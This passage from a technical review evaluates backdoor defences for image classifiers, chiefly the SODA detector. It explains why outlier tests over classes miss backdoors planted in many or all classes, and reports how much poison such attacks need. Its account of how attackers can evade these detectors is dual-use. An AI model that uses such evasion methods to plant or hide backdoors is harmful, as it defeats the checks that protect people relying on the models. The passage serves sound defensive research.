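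EX-RAY did much better than the table suggests. On CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST, it gave all eight backdoored networks a probability above 67% and all four clean ones below 41%. It failed on the other three collections. Both backdoored sign-language networks and both backdoored Caltech101 networks scored below 23%, although the clean network in each collection scored even lower.

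Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed *EX-RAY* to deal with natural triggers in clean models. In one clean ImageNet model, a small patch with the eyes and beak of a junco made the model misclassify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. EX-RAY takes a trigger generated by another scanner and finds the neurons that the trigger relies on. It then finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between pictures of the two classes also swaps the model's classifications. If the two sets overlap heavily, EX-RAY dismisses the trigger as ordinary differences between the classes.

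On TrojAI models, this removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms from ABS, an earlier scanner, but increased false negatives by up to 30%. It might wrongly dismiss a semantic backdoor between similar classes, since the trigger is itself a natural feature. Sun and colleagues don't explain the failures on the last three collections. Still, their general claim that existing methods don't work on semantic backdoors is too strong, given the nine detections and no false alarms.

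### Other layers and unequal classes

SODA normally examines the last dense layer. Sun and colleagues repeated the detection at three earlier depths in the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, two backdoored and one clean.

| Layer | Green car | Striped wall | Clean network | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Found | Found | No alarm | Under 1 minute |
| Deep | Found | Found | No alarm | About 1.5 minutes |
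| Middle | Found | Missed | No alarm | About 2.3 hours |
| Shallow | Missed | Missed | No alarm | About 9.7 hours |

The developers conclude that the last layer is the best choice, because it works as well as the deep layer and has fewer neurons to analyse. At the last layer, however, the attribution may be no more than a weight. Neurons further back affect the logits through later computations, so intervening on them can measure something that no single weight contains. The success at the deep layer is still only slim evidence that the causal analysis adds much, because there were just two backdoored networks.

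Sun and colleagues also tested whether SODA mistakes a rare class for a backdoored one. They trained four clean networks on the coloured digits. One training set had equal numbers of each digit, and the others had only 30%, 10% or 1% as many 5s as each other digit. The 1% set had 50 pictures of a 5 and 5,000 of every other digit. SODA classified all four networks as clean. Together with the main experiment, this makes 11 clean networks without a false alarm. That raises the lower bound on the true negative rate from 65% to 76%, although five of the 11 networks come from the same collection.

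The paper concludes that class imbalance doesn't affect detection. The four networks had no backdoors, so they could only test for false alarms. The evidence that SODA can find backdoors despite imbalance comes from the traffic sign and Caltech101 datasets, which are naturally unbalanced and where SODA found all four backdoors.

### Removal

After SODA's repair, the attack success rate was 0% in all 14 networks. Accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points on average, and the optimisation took between 14 seconds and just over 4 minutes.

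The effect on accuracy varied a good deal. The larger green-car network lost 4.9 points, while the digit network with the black background gained 2.2. The sign-language network that confused A with E fell only 4.1 points, from 99.88% to 95.74%, but it made about 35 times as many mistakes as before.

Sun and colleagues report accuracy only over all classes, which could hide damage concentrated in the target class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so an overall loss of 4.9 points could, in the worst case, be a loss of 49 points in one class. An attack success rate of 0% also means only that the repaired network assigned no triggered picture to the target class. The rate would be 0% even if the network classified green cars as trucks.

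Another problem is that the success rates seem to rest on only about seven pictures of green cars and six of cars in front of striped walls. Other removal methods lowered the success rate on the green-car networks by amounts such as 14.3, 28.6, 71.4 and 85.7 percentage points, which are one, two, five and six sevenths. The changes for the striped-wall networks are close to multiples of one sixth, and one of those networks started at 83.3%, or five sixths.

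Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found only a few dozen such pictures in all of CIFAR-10, and *PRECAD* (2021), a paper on federated learning, reports four striped-wall cars in the test set. If the repaired network misclassified none of seven green cars, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 35%, again with a one-sided 95% bound. For six pictures, the bound is 39%. The coloured digits give firmer evidence, because the success rates for the blue 8s fit a test set of 59 pictures, and zero successes out of 59 gives a bound of 5%.

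Five other removal methods did worse overall. The table gives averages over the 14 networks, calculated from the results for each network.

| Method | Average attack success afterwards | Networks below 15% | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 0% | 14 | −2.0 |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | 34% | 5 | −2.6 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 52% | 5 | −1.9 |
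| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | 68% | 4 | −2.3 |
| Randomized smoothing | 92% | 0 | −1.7 |
| MOTH | 92% | 1 | −11.1 |

NAD first fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean pictures. It then retrains the original so that its hidden layers respond most strongly to the same parts of a picture as the copy's do. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) had reduced average attack success from 99% to 7.2% this way, using 5% of the clean data against six attacks with artificial triggers. NAD completely removed three of the semantic backdoors: the 2s on black and both Caltech101 backdoors. But the two Caltech101 networks lost 16.5 and 9.9 points of accuracy, and NAD had almost no effect on the backdoors in the sign-language networks.

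ANP looks for neurons that cause errors when their weights and constants change slightly, and prunes them. Its premise is close to SODA's, because a disturbance can activate a backdoor neuron that is inactive on clean pictures. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) cut the success rate of six attacks with artificial triggers by an average of 96 percentage points with 1% clean data. In the developers' experiments, ANP cut the success rate of both traffic-sign backdoors and the blue 8s to about zero, with little loss of accuracy for two of the three. It left the success rate unchanged in both clothing networks, both Caltech101 networks and one sign-language network. In the smaller green-car network it reduced the success rate to 14%, which is probably one picture out of seven.

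DFR retrains only the last layer, on a small set of pictures balanced between groups with and without a misleading feature. It brought four backdoors below 15%, including both digit backdoors. But a defender who doesn't know that green is the trigger can't balance the data for green, so these tests gave DFR little chance to work as intended. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that DFR leaves a network susceptible even to the ordinary misleading correlations it was designed to counter.

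The last two methods' failures are easier to understand. Randomized smoothing averages the model's answers over noisy copies of a picture, but a green car is still green with noise added. *DECK* (2022) describes MOTH as using Neural Cleanse to generate triggers between pairs of classes, then training the network to resist them, so it has the same trouble representing green paint as a small trigger. MOTH did remove the "keep left" backdoor, but that network lost 26 points of accuracy.

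SODA has the best record of the six by a wide margin, even allowing for the small test sets. Sun and colleagues don't test the repair without the manufactured pictures, or with all the weights free to change, so it isn't clear how much the pictures and the choice of responsible neurons each contribute.

### The choice of networks and triggers

SODA's developers used six datasets and seven network designs in their experiments, a wide range by the standards of the field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most used three datasets and one to three types of model, and few used more than six datasets.

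The experiments use only one architecture for each dataset except CIFAR-10, so a reader can't tell whether a rival defence failed on Caltech101 because of the images or because of ShuffleNetV2. All the architectures are convolutional networks, and the largest dataset by number of classes has 101. Abad and colleagues reran several defences, but not SODA, on datasets of increasing difficulty. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and more than a million images, only one defence both stopped the attacks and kept the model accurate. Good results on small images are therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on large ones.

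Sun and colleagues chose trigger features that a person can easily name, which they acknowledge is a limitation. They expect SODA to work equally well on features that people can't interpret, but they haven't tested this. Several of the backdoors also involve pairs of classes that already look alike, such as car and truck, T-shirt and pullover, shirt and coat, or 8 and 3. This resemblance makes the victim class easier for SODA to find, but it can't fully explain the results, because SODA was also right about the kangaroos and the green cars.

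Every backdoored network had one victim class and one target class. Sun and colleagues chose this setting because earlier work had found that backdoors limited to one victim class were hard to detect. A search for one odd class is also most likely to work in this setting.

### An attacker who knows about SODA

Sun and colleagues tested their defence against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and tries to get around it. About 58% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed consider such an attacker, as do 67% of those from security conferences. Abad and colleagues caution that such a test alone doesn't show that a defence works.

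Sun and colleagues dismiss two possible attack strategies without testing them. They argue that knowing SODA's settings gives the attacker no advantage, and that the attacker can't adjust a trigger that is already a natural feature. But the attacker could choose a different natural feature, trying several on practice models until one escaped detection.

The strategy the developers did test trains a network both to be accurate and to make its last layer's activations more alike across inputs. They hoped this uniformity would hide the unusual pattern of the backdoored class. They trained nine networks to classify 8s on blue as 3s, each with more emphasis on uniformity than the one before.

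SODA found the right pair of classes in seven of the nine networks. In six of these, accuracy was still above 98% and the attack worked at least 91% of the time, so the attacker's extra aim had done little damage but had not hidden the backdoor. In the seventh, accuracy had dropped to 77%. SODA missed the backdoor only in the last two networks, whose accuracy of 21% and 11% was too low for any customer to accept, since guessing among ten digits gives about 10%.

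This shows that one disguise fails on one backdoor. The attacker's extra aim concerned how strongly neurons respond to different pictures, whereas SODA compares how strongly they affect different classes. If those effects are just the final weights, making the activations alike doesn't necessarily make the weights alike, and the attacker in this test wasn't directly targeting the quantity SODA measures.

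The test also kept a single target class, so none of the nine networks had backdoors in the other classes. Such backdoors might have made the target stand out less.

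## What the outlier test can and cannot see

SODA finds a target class by comparing each class of a model with the others. Berta and colleagues remark that an attacker might counter this by training a backdoor into every class. This is a problem for any detector that relies on an outlier test over classes, because there is no clean class left to compare with.

Researchers still build detectors this way. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) presents a detector for image classifiers based on the vision-language model CLIP. The detector relies on the assumption that a backdoor creates a shortcut only to the target class. The detector in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) scores each class from the model's weights and flags the model if the top score is an outlier.

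### Why an equal shift is invisible

Let s_i be the score of class i and M the median of all the scores. The anomaly indices depend only on the distances |s_i − M|. Now suppose that an attack on every class adds the same amount k to every score. Then

new median = M + k

new distance = |(s_i + k) − (M + k)| = |s_i − M|

The distances don't change, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) and the anomaly indices don't either. The test therefore gives the same verdict as it would if the model were clean, whatever the threshold. This also holds if the test uses the mean of the distances, as the SODA paper's wording suggests. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also leaves the anomaly indices unchanged, because it multiplies both the distances and the MAD by that number.

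The scores may still reveal the attack. For each class, the detector that Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) describe in *MM-BD* searches for the input that makes the class's logit exceed all the others by the widest margin. A backdoor tends to make this margin abnormally large for the target class. They acknowledge that if every class is a target, no normal scores are left for comparison, and they call the outlier test "ill-posed" in that case.

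They then trained ten CIFAR-10 models in which every class was the target of its own stamped-patch backdoor, and compared the margins with those from ten clean models. On a plot of true positive rate against false positive rate, the area under the curve for false positive rates below 0.25 was 0.247, out of a possible 0.25. A threshold set from outside the model could therefore separate attacked classes from clean ones almost perfectly, at least for these patches.

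### From one attacked class to ten

The ten correlations from SODA's digit example can illustrate what happens between these extremes. Class 3, the real target, had a correlation of 0.45. An imaginary clean model has an ordinary 0.68 for class 3 and the same correlations as before for the other nine classes. In this illustration, each backdoor lowers the correlation of its own target class by 0.23 and affects no others. The equal drop is an assumption, because Sun and colleagues never trained a network with several targets.

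| Classes attacked | Median | MAD | Largest index on the low side | Classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.685 | 0.025 | 2.3 (class 8) | 8 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.035 | 4.4 (class 3) | 3 |
| 0, 3 | 0.665 | 0.05 | 2.9 (class 3) | 0, 3 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.665 | 0.06 | 2.9 (class 1) | 0, 1, 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.63 | 0.095 | 1.6 (class 1) | None |
| 0 to 4 | 0.545 | 0.105 | 0.9 (class 1) | None |
| 0 to 6 | 0.47 | 0.025 | 1.6 (class 1) | None |
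| All ten | 0.455 | 0.025 | 2.3 (class 8) | 8 |

With three classes attacked, the test still flags all three, with indices of 2.3, 2.4 and 2.9. After a fourth attack it flags none. With all ten attacked, every index is the same as in the clean model.

Class 8 triggers an alarm by chance in the clean model, and therefore also when all ten classes are attacked. Someone who tested only attacked models would count the second alarm as a success. Youden's J, which also accounts for clean models, would be 0 here. The alarm is marginal, because the published correlations have only two decimals and a MAD of 0.025 is sensitive to rounding.

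Attacking four classes doesn't always hide the backdoors from the test. If the attacker picks classes 1, 3, 8 and 9, most of which had low scores before the attack, the six clean classes have similar scores and the test flags all four attacked classes, with indices between 3.1 and 4.2. The result also depends on the exact rule. The only version that reproduces the paper's published result for the digits uses the mean deviation without the constant 1.4826. With that version, the test still narrowly flags class 1 when classes 0 to 3 are attacked, but it flags none when class 4 is also attacked.

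### How attacked classes hide one another

The outliers distort the measurements used to detect them, an effect statisticians call masking. In the table, the first four attacks lower the median from 0.685 to 0.63 and nearly quadruple the MAD. Class 1 is then 0.22 below the median, but the test would only flag a distance of more than 0.28. Even a single attack has some of this effect. Once class 3 is a target, the index of class 8 drops from 2.3 to 1.5, and the test no longer flags class 8 by accident.

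The breakdown point of an estimate is the share of bad values that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) credits the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. According to *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017), the median and the MAD both withstand almost 50% bad values, the most possible because the clean data must be the majority.

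The test can still fail when well below 50% of the classes are attacked. Wang and colleagues saw Neural Cleanse fail on traffic signs with about a fifth of the classes attacked. The breakdown point only guarantees that bad values can't move the median and the MAD without limit, and they can still move them far enough to hide a backdoor with a moderate effect. With classes 0 to 3 attacked, a drop of 0.30 instead of 0.23 would expose class 1, and a drop of 0.38 would expose all four.

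When five of the ten classes are attacked, a larger drop no longer makes them easier to detect. The median lies halfway between the attacked and the clean classes, so as the gap widens, all ten classes become nearly the same distance from it. The MAD approaches that distance too, so every index approaches 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model with only two classes always has this same anomaly index, 0.67, because both scores are equally far from their median. Neural Cleanse can therefore never flag a two-class model, even if only one class has a backdoor.

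A better estimate of the middle wouldn't solve the problem. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* explains that the highest possible breakdown point is 1/2 for an equivariant estimate, which is one that shifts and stretches with the data. A constant has a breakdown point of 1 because no data can move it, but statisticians exclude constants as a degenerate case. A constant can still be useful to a defender who has an independent reason to choose it. The detector in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) compares each class's score with a fixed threshold of 1/2, so an attack on one class doesn't change the threshold for another.

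Another option is to exclude suspicious scores when estimating what is normal. MM-BD leaves out the largest score, which protects its estimate from one attacked class but not from a second. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) first selects a group of suspicious class pairs, then calculates the median and the MAD from the remaining pairs, because attacked pairs would bias the estimate.

### Attacks also change what SODA compares each class with

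SODA has a second problem before the outlier test. It correlates each class's attributions with the average of the other classes' attributions, and if some of those classes have backdoors, the average includes their effects. Neural Cleanse doesn't have this problem because it measures each trigger without averaging over the other classes.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each class's list of attributions is the sum of a pattern that all classes share, a pattern of its own and, if the class is a target, a backdoor pattern. Suppose also that these parts are uncorrelated with one another. If the shared pattern has variance 1 and each class's own pattern has variance v, the score of every class in a clean ten-class model is

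1 / √((1 + v)(1 + v/9))

The 9 appears because averaging over nine classes divides the variance of their individual patterns by nine. A score of 0.68 requires v = 0.96. For a single attack to lower the target's score to 0.45, as in the digit example, the backdoor pattern must have a variance of 2.5.

With several attacks, the outlier test's result depends on whether the backdoors rely on the same neurons. The table shows the two extremes, where the backdoor patterns are all unrelated or all identical.

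| Classes attacked | Unrelated patterns: attacked classes | Unrelated patterns: clean classes | Same pattern: attacked classes | Same pattern: clean classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.68 | – | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.40 | – | 0.87 | – |

If the patterns are unrelated, they mostly cancel out in the average. Every attacked class keeps a low score, and an attack on all ten classes lowers every score to about 0.40. This is close to the equal shift in the worked example, and the outlier test can't detect it.

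If the patterns are the same, the attacked classes resemble one another. With three targets, their scores are already slightly higher than those of the clean classes, so a search for low scores would miss them. With ten targets, every score rises to 0.87, and the model looks more uniform than a clean one. A fixed threshold that flags low scores would detect the unrelated patterns but not identical ones.

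Real attacks probably fall in between. An all-to-all attack uses one trigger for every class, so the neurons that respond to the trigger may matter to all the logits. SODA also drops the sign of each effect, so a neuron that raises one logit and lowers another looks similar in both lists. Ten backdoors that use ten different natural features are less likely to share neurons.

### When an attack on every class would still show

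The outlier test responds to differences between the shifts. Suppose an attacker puts a backdoor in every class of the digit model, and the score of class 3 falls by 0.33 while the others fall by 0.10. The common drop of 0.10 cancels out, so the indices are the same as when class 3 alone falls by 0.23. Class 3 again gets an index of 4.4, and the test flags the model but doesn't find the other nine backdoors.

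Uneven drops help only if a few classes stand well apart from the rest. If the drops rise in equal steps, from 0 for class 0 to 0.45 for class 9, the scores spread out and the MAD grows with them. The largest index is then 1.7 and the test flags nothing, although the drop for class 9 is almost twice the drop for class 3 in the original example.

If most but not all classes are attacked, the clean ones can become the outliers. With classes 0 to 6 attacked in the worked example, classes 7, 8 and 9 are high outliers, with indices of 7.3, 3.5 and 5.1. SODA does not flag them because it tests only for low scores. A two-sided test would correctly flag the model, but it would misidentify the three clean classes as the attacked ones.

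A defender can also test pairs of classes for outliers. An all-to-all attack on ten classes uses only ten of the 90 ordered pairs of source and target, so most pairs remain clean and the median and MAD do not break down. *UMD* and *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) both apply outlier tests to pairs, using the size of the trigger that moves inputs from one class to another.

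Comparing pairs of classes probably wouldn't fix SODA. The source class makes no difference if the attributions are only weights, and backdoors made with added images have no source class. Comparing pairs also produces many more scores, which makes a false alarm more likely.

### How often a clean model should fail

A normally distributed score has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations below the middle. This sounds like a low false-alarm rate, but the test gives every class a chance to fail. If the scores are independent and the defender knows the true middle and spread, the chance that at least one of n clean classes falls below the threshold is

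1 − 0.977ⁿ

Xiang and colleagues point out that with a constant threshold, this chance approaches 100% as the number of scores grows. They therefore raise the threshold with n so that the largest of n normal scores exceeds it only 5% of the time. The table shows both calculations for the class counts in SODA's experiments, using the unrounded tail probability.

| Classes | Chance of a false alarm with a threshold of 2 | Threshold for a 5% chance |
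|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 29 | 49% | 2.92 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 101 | 90% | 3.29 |

The same arithmetic may explain why Neural Cleanse flagged 23 clean classes in a face-recognition model that recognizes 1,283 people, since chance alone would produce about 29 such flags.

Having few classes causes a different problem, because the defender has to estimate the normal spread from very few scores. MM-BD corrects for the number of classes, but on CIFAR-10 it has only nine scores for this estimate. A setting that should have given 5% false alarms gave 11.3%. A stricter setting removed the false alarms but lowered the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%.

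Tests on class pairs involve more scores than tests on single classes, and some classes naturally look alike. When Xiang and colleagues applied a plain MAD test to the trigger sizes of all class pairs, it flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 models, although the target false-alarm rate was 5%. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* uses a threshold of 7 for pairs and still reports a false pair in one all-to-all attack.

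### Why SODA raised no false alarms

Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 11 clean networks with a total of 253 classes and got no false alarms. If the class scores were independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 2 would produce no false alarms only about 0.3% of the time. Neural Cleanse, which uses a similar outlier test, flagged three of the seven clean networks in the main experiment. In the *MM-BD* experiments, it flagged between 33% and 70% of the clean models, depending on the dataset.

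Dependence between the scores doesn't by itself explain the gap. A random disturbance that raises or lowers all of a model's scores together cancels out, just as an equal shift does. The remaining differences can still produce outliers as often as independent scores would.

The scores may have fewer extreme values than a normal distribution. If they were spread evenly over a range, for example, even the lowest possible score would have an index of only about 1.35. The digit example gives little support for this possibility, since class 8 reaches 2.3 when class 3 has an ordinary score, but it covers only one network.

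SODA's program may also use a different rule from the one in the paper. Under the paper's literal definition, which uses the mean deviation and the constant 1.4826, the chance of 11 clean results rises to about 10%. Without the constant, it falls to about one in two million. If the program discards a target when it finds no victim class, that search could act as a second filter, but the paper doesn't describe such a step. The lack of false alarms is also less surprising if Sun and colleagues chose the settings after looking at the same networks.

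A stricter threshold would be the simplest explanation for the record. Iglewicz and Hoaglin, in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, recommend 3.5 for a score based on the MAD. At that threshold, all 11 clean networks would pass about 94% of the time if the scores were normally distributed. Class 3 in the digit example, with its index of 4.4, would still be flagged. But if class 0 in the worked example also had a backdoor, the test would miss both.

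## Experiments with backdoors in many or all classes

In theory, an outlier test over classes should miss a model in which every class has a backdoor of about the same strength. Several groups have trained models with many target classes to test defences on them. Most used artificial triggers and tried Neural Cleanse as the outlier test. Berta and colleagues tested SODA directly, using natural triggers.

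### From one target class to ten

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) gave each of 43 traffic-sign classes its own trigger. The highest anomaly index that Neural Cleanse found in four such models was 1.8, below the threshold of 2. The index also stayed below 2 for the models in *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022), where the attacker can choose any class as the target at the time of the attack and succeeds almost 100% of the time on four datasets. However, this attacker controls the whole training process, not just part of the data.

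Neither group tested attacks with more than one target class but fewer than all of them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested one, two, five, eight and ten target classes on CIFAR-10 in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*. This is a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse. Every attack used the same small white square as its trigger, on 5% of the training pictures, and a picture's true class determined its target. With two targets, for example, the square might make the model label cats, dogs and ships as trucks and everything else as birds. With ten targets, each class was mapped to the next one on the list, which is an all-to-all attack.

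They then applied six defences. Two of them work on a finished model. Neural Cleanse retrains the model to resist any suspicious trigger it has found, and fine-pruning deletes parts of the network that barely respond to clean pictures. The other four had access to the training data. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and The Victim and the Beneficiary (V&B) try to separate poisoned pictures from clean ones during training. IBD and SCALE-UP normally check single inputs, but here they picked out suspicious training pictures for the model to unlearn. SODA's defender couldn't use these four without the poisoned training set, which that defender doesn't have.

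The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over five runs, as Wang and colleagues published it in 2026.

| Target classes | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | ABL | V&B | IBD | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 79.3 | 86.0 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 46.6 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 71.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 43.0 | 53.9 |
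| 8 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 47.1 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 51.6 | 68.8 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 5.8 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 72.5 | 73.3 |

With one target, every defence reduced the success rate to 12.1% or less. With several targets, it stayed above 70% in 14 of the 24 combinations and fell below 20% in only three.

Neural Cleanse already had no effect with two targets. Wang and colleagues found that with one target, the trigger it recovered for the target class was much smaller than those for the other nine. With more targets, all ten triggers were similar in size, so Neural Cleanse found no outlier, classified the model as clean and removed nothing.

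This early failure probably comes from the scores themselves rather than from masking. Neural Cleanse looks for a single change that sends pictures from all the other classes into the class under test. With two targets, the white square sends only some of the classes to each, so the square alone no longer meets the requirement for either target. The search has to find a bigger change, as it does for a clean class, and the target's score no longer stands out. Masking is a less likely explanation because two outliers among ten scores don't usually hide each other, and the test could still find three in the worked example with SODA's correlations.

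The traffic-sign experiment by Li and colleagues is therefore better evidence against the outlier test itself. Each class had its own trigger, which was meant to make the model assign pictures from any other class to that one. Every class should have been easy to reach from the others, and the test still found no outliers.

### Why the other defences failed

The other defences don't look for an odd class out, so they must have failed for other reasons. ABL assumes that a model learns poisoned pictures faster than clean ones. Wang and colleagues plotted the loss during early training and found that this held only when the backdoor had one target class. With ten, the loss was higher on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones. With one target, the model only has to learn that a white square means "truck", but with ten it has to recognise the original class and then map it to the right target,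 which is harder than the normal task.

IBD instead amplifies certain internal parameters of the network. This disturbs the network's answers on clean pictures but not on poisoned ones, because the network has overfitted to the trigger. Again, the answers on poisoned pictures stayed stable only when the backdoor had one target.

IBD did better when each target had its own trigger. When Wang and colleagues used patches of different intensities for different targets, IBD kept the attack success rate below 40% for every number of targets they tried. They explain that such an attack amounts to several single-target attacks in one model, each of which still overfits to its trigger. An every-class attack with natural triggers, such as flowers for one class and fish for another, is more like this attack than the one with a shared square, so the failures in the table may not all carry over to semantic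 backdoors.

Fine-pruning was the exception, as it did better when the number of targets rose from two to ten, and with ten it nearly eliminated the backdoor. With eight targets the standard deviation was 40 percentage points, so it evidently worked in some runs and failed in others. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-pruning should struggle with several targets because a triggered picture activates much the same neurons as a clean one, which leaves no separate backdoor neurons to prune. That doesn't fit the ten-target result, which they don't explain. The ten-target result may also not be dependable, because when they poisoned less of the data (0.2% to 0.6%), fine-pruning left the attack with average success rates between 23% and 45%.

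### What more targets cost the attacker

Adding targets to defeat a detector weakens the backdoor. With 5% of the data poisoned, going from one target to ten lowered the success rate from 97.4% to 86.7%. The drop was much larger with 0.2% poisoned, or 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. The success rate was then 87.8% with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten, presumably because the model has to learn ten associations from the same 100 pictures.

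The small attack was also easier to remove, at least for a defender who controls training. At 0.2% poisoning, ABL reduced the ten-target attack's success rate to 2.3%. Neural Cleanse only reduced it from 43.8% to 40.9%.

These numbers are for a simple choice of which class goes to which target. Wang and colleagues found that a better choice raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 by five to nine points on average, so part of the drop in success rate is avoidable. At poisoning rates up to 1%, the ordinary accuracy of their backdoored models was within half a percentage point of a clean model's, so a customer who only measured accuracy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

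Giving each class its own patch can also require poisoning so much data that the model loses accuracy. Doan and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for their own attack. The patches worked 49% of the time when 10% of the data was poisoned and 99% of the time when half was, but poisoning half the data lowered the model's accuracy by almost six points, which a customer might well notice.

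Some kinds of network may be more resistant to these attacks. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes an all-to-all attack on networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The attack succeeded only 64% of the time on a hand-gesture dataset, and doubling the share of poisoned examples unexpectedly reduced the success rate to 12%.

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) showed that an attack on a thousand classes can need much less poison than these results might suggest. The attack targeted all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K with 2,000 poisoned pictures, which is two per class and about 0.15% of the training set. On average, the model assigned 80% of triggered pictures to the class the attacker had chosen. With 5,000 poisoned pictures, the rate was 95.5%.

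The attack needs so few poisoned pictures because the triggers for similar classes are similar, so learning one helps the model learn others. In one experiment, Schneider and colleagues poisoned a single picture in each of 100 classes. As they poisoned more pictures in the other 900 classes, the success rate for those 100 rose from almost zero to over 70%. Learning one random, unrelated trigger did not help the model learn others. Random triggers worked 2.1% of the time with 5,000 poisoned pictures, although they reached 100% with 8,000.

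With 12,000 poisoned pictures, the attack worked 92% of the time on a dataset with 4,000 classes but only 47% of the time on one with 6,000.

Schneider and colleagues ran four defences on the ImageNet-1K models, including Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, with 1% of the clean data. They stopped any defence that lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. The attack's success rate fell from 80% to between 70% and 74% in the models trained with 2,000 poisoned images, and by at most one point in those trained with 5,000. The researchers call anomaly detection over classes "poorly suited" to this attack because every class is a target.

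It isn't clear how much of this failure is due to the number of targets, because Schneider and colleagues didn't run the same defences on a model with a single target or report the anomaly indices. They also note that earlier work had found backdoors in ImageNet-1K models hard to remove. The experiment is good evidence that an every-class backdoor can need little poisoned data, but weaker evidence of why the defences missed it.

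### How Berta and colleagues tested SODA

None of these experiments included SODA. Its attributions may be little more than the weights of the final layer, and *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports that all-to-all attacks leave anomalies in the final-layer parameters of every class. SODA could therefore measure an anomaly in every class and still find no class that differs from the rest.

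Berta and colleagues trained sets of 28 ResNet-18 models, 14 clean and 14 with backdoors. The clean models in a set differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images.

In each backdoored CIFAR-10 model, one class also included a broad category from CIFAR-100. One model had to classify fruit and vegetables as horses. Berta and colleagues excluded the category that a clean model was already most inclined to put in the chosen class, because that would have been close to a natural backdoor. With standard training, the backdoors worked about 90% of the time, and the models were as accurate as the clean ones.

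As a side effect of the backdoors, the attacked class in many of the models became something like a catch-all for unfamiliar pictures. These models also assigned pictures from other outside categories to this class, even though the attacker hadn't added them.

### Standard and adversarial training

Berta and colleagues trained one set of CIFAR-10 models in the standard way and two sets with adversarial training. Changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice can often fool an ordinary classifier. Adversarial training exposes the model to such changes while it learns, to make it less sensitive to them.

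Standard training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training adds a search inside this process. For each picture x with label y, it looks for the altered picture x′ on which the model does worst, and then adjusts the weights to do better on x′:

minimise over the weights: the sum, over all training pictures, of max loss(model's output on x′, y)

The maximum is over all x′ in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a limit ε. Berta and colleagues used limits of 4/255 and 8/255, which allow each colour value to change by at most 4 or 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The larger limit produces a more robust model, meaning one whose answers are harder to change with small disturbances.

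Unlike the standard models, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models also learned from a million extra generated images, which made up 70% of each training batch. A difference between the standard set and the two adversarial sets could therefore come from the extra data rather than the adversarial training. The two adversarial sets differed mainly in the limit ε and in the search for the worst x′, which was longer at the larger limit.

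### Youden's J

Berta and colleagues scored the detectors by Youden's J, which is the true positive rate (the share of backdoored models that the detector flags) plus the true negative rate (the share of clean models that it passes) minus 1. A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that flags every model scores 0, as does one that flags none, and a detector that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

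Plain accuracy can be misleading when most models are clean. If 90 out of 100 models are clean, a detector that labels them all clean has 90% accuracy but a J of 0.

In a set with 14 backdoored and 14 clean models, every correct verdict adds 1/14, or about 0.07, to J. A J of 0 means 14 correct verdicts out of 28, and a J of 0.64 means 23. The score doesn't distinguish missed backdoors from false alarms. A detector that catches nine of the 14 backdoored models with no false alarms gets 0.64, and so does one that catches all 14 but flags five clean models.

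### SODA's results

Berta and colleagues made two choices that favour SODA. They ran it with settings that its code repository recommends for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, and reported the setting that did best. They also scored only whether it correctly classified a model as backdoored or clean, so flagging a backdoored model counted as a success even if SODA got the target class wrong.

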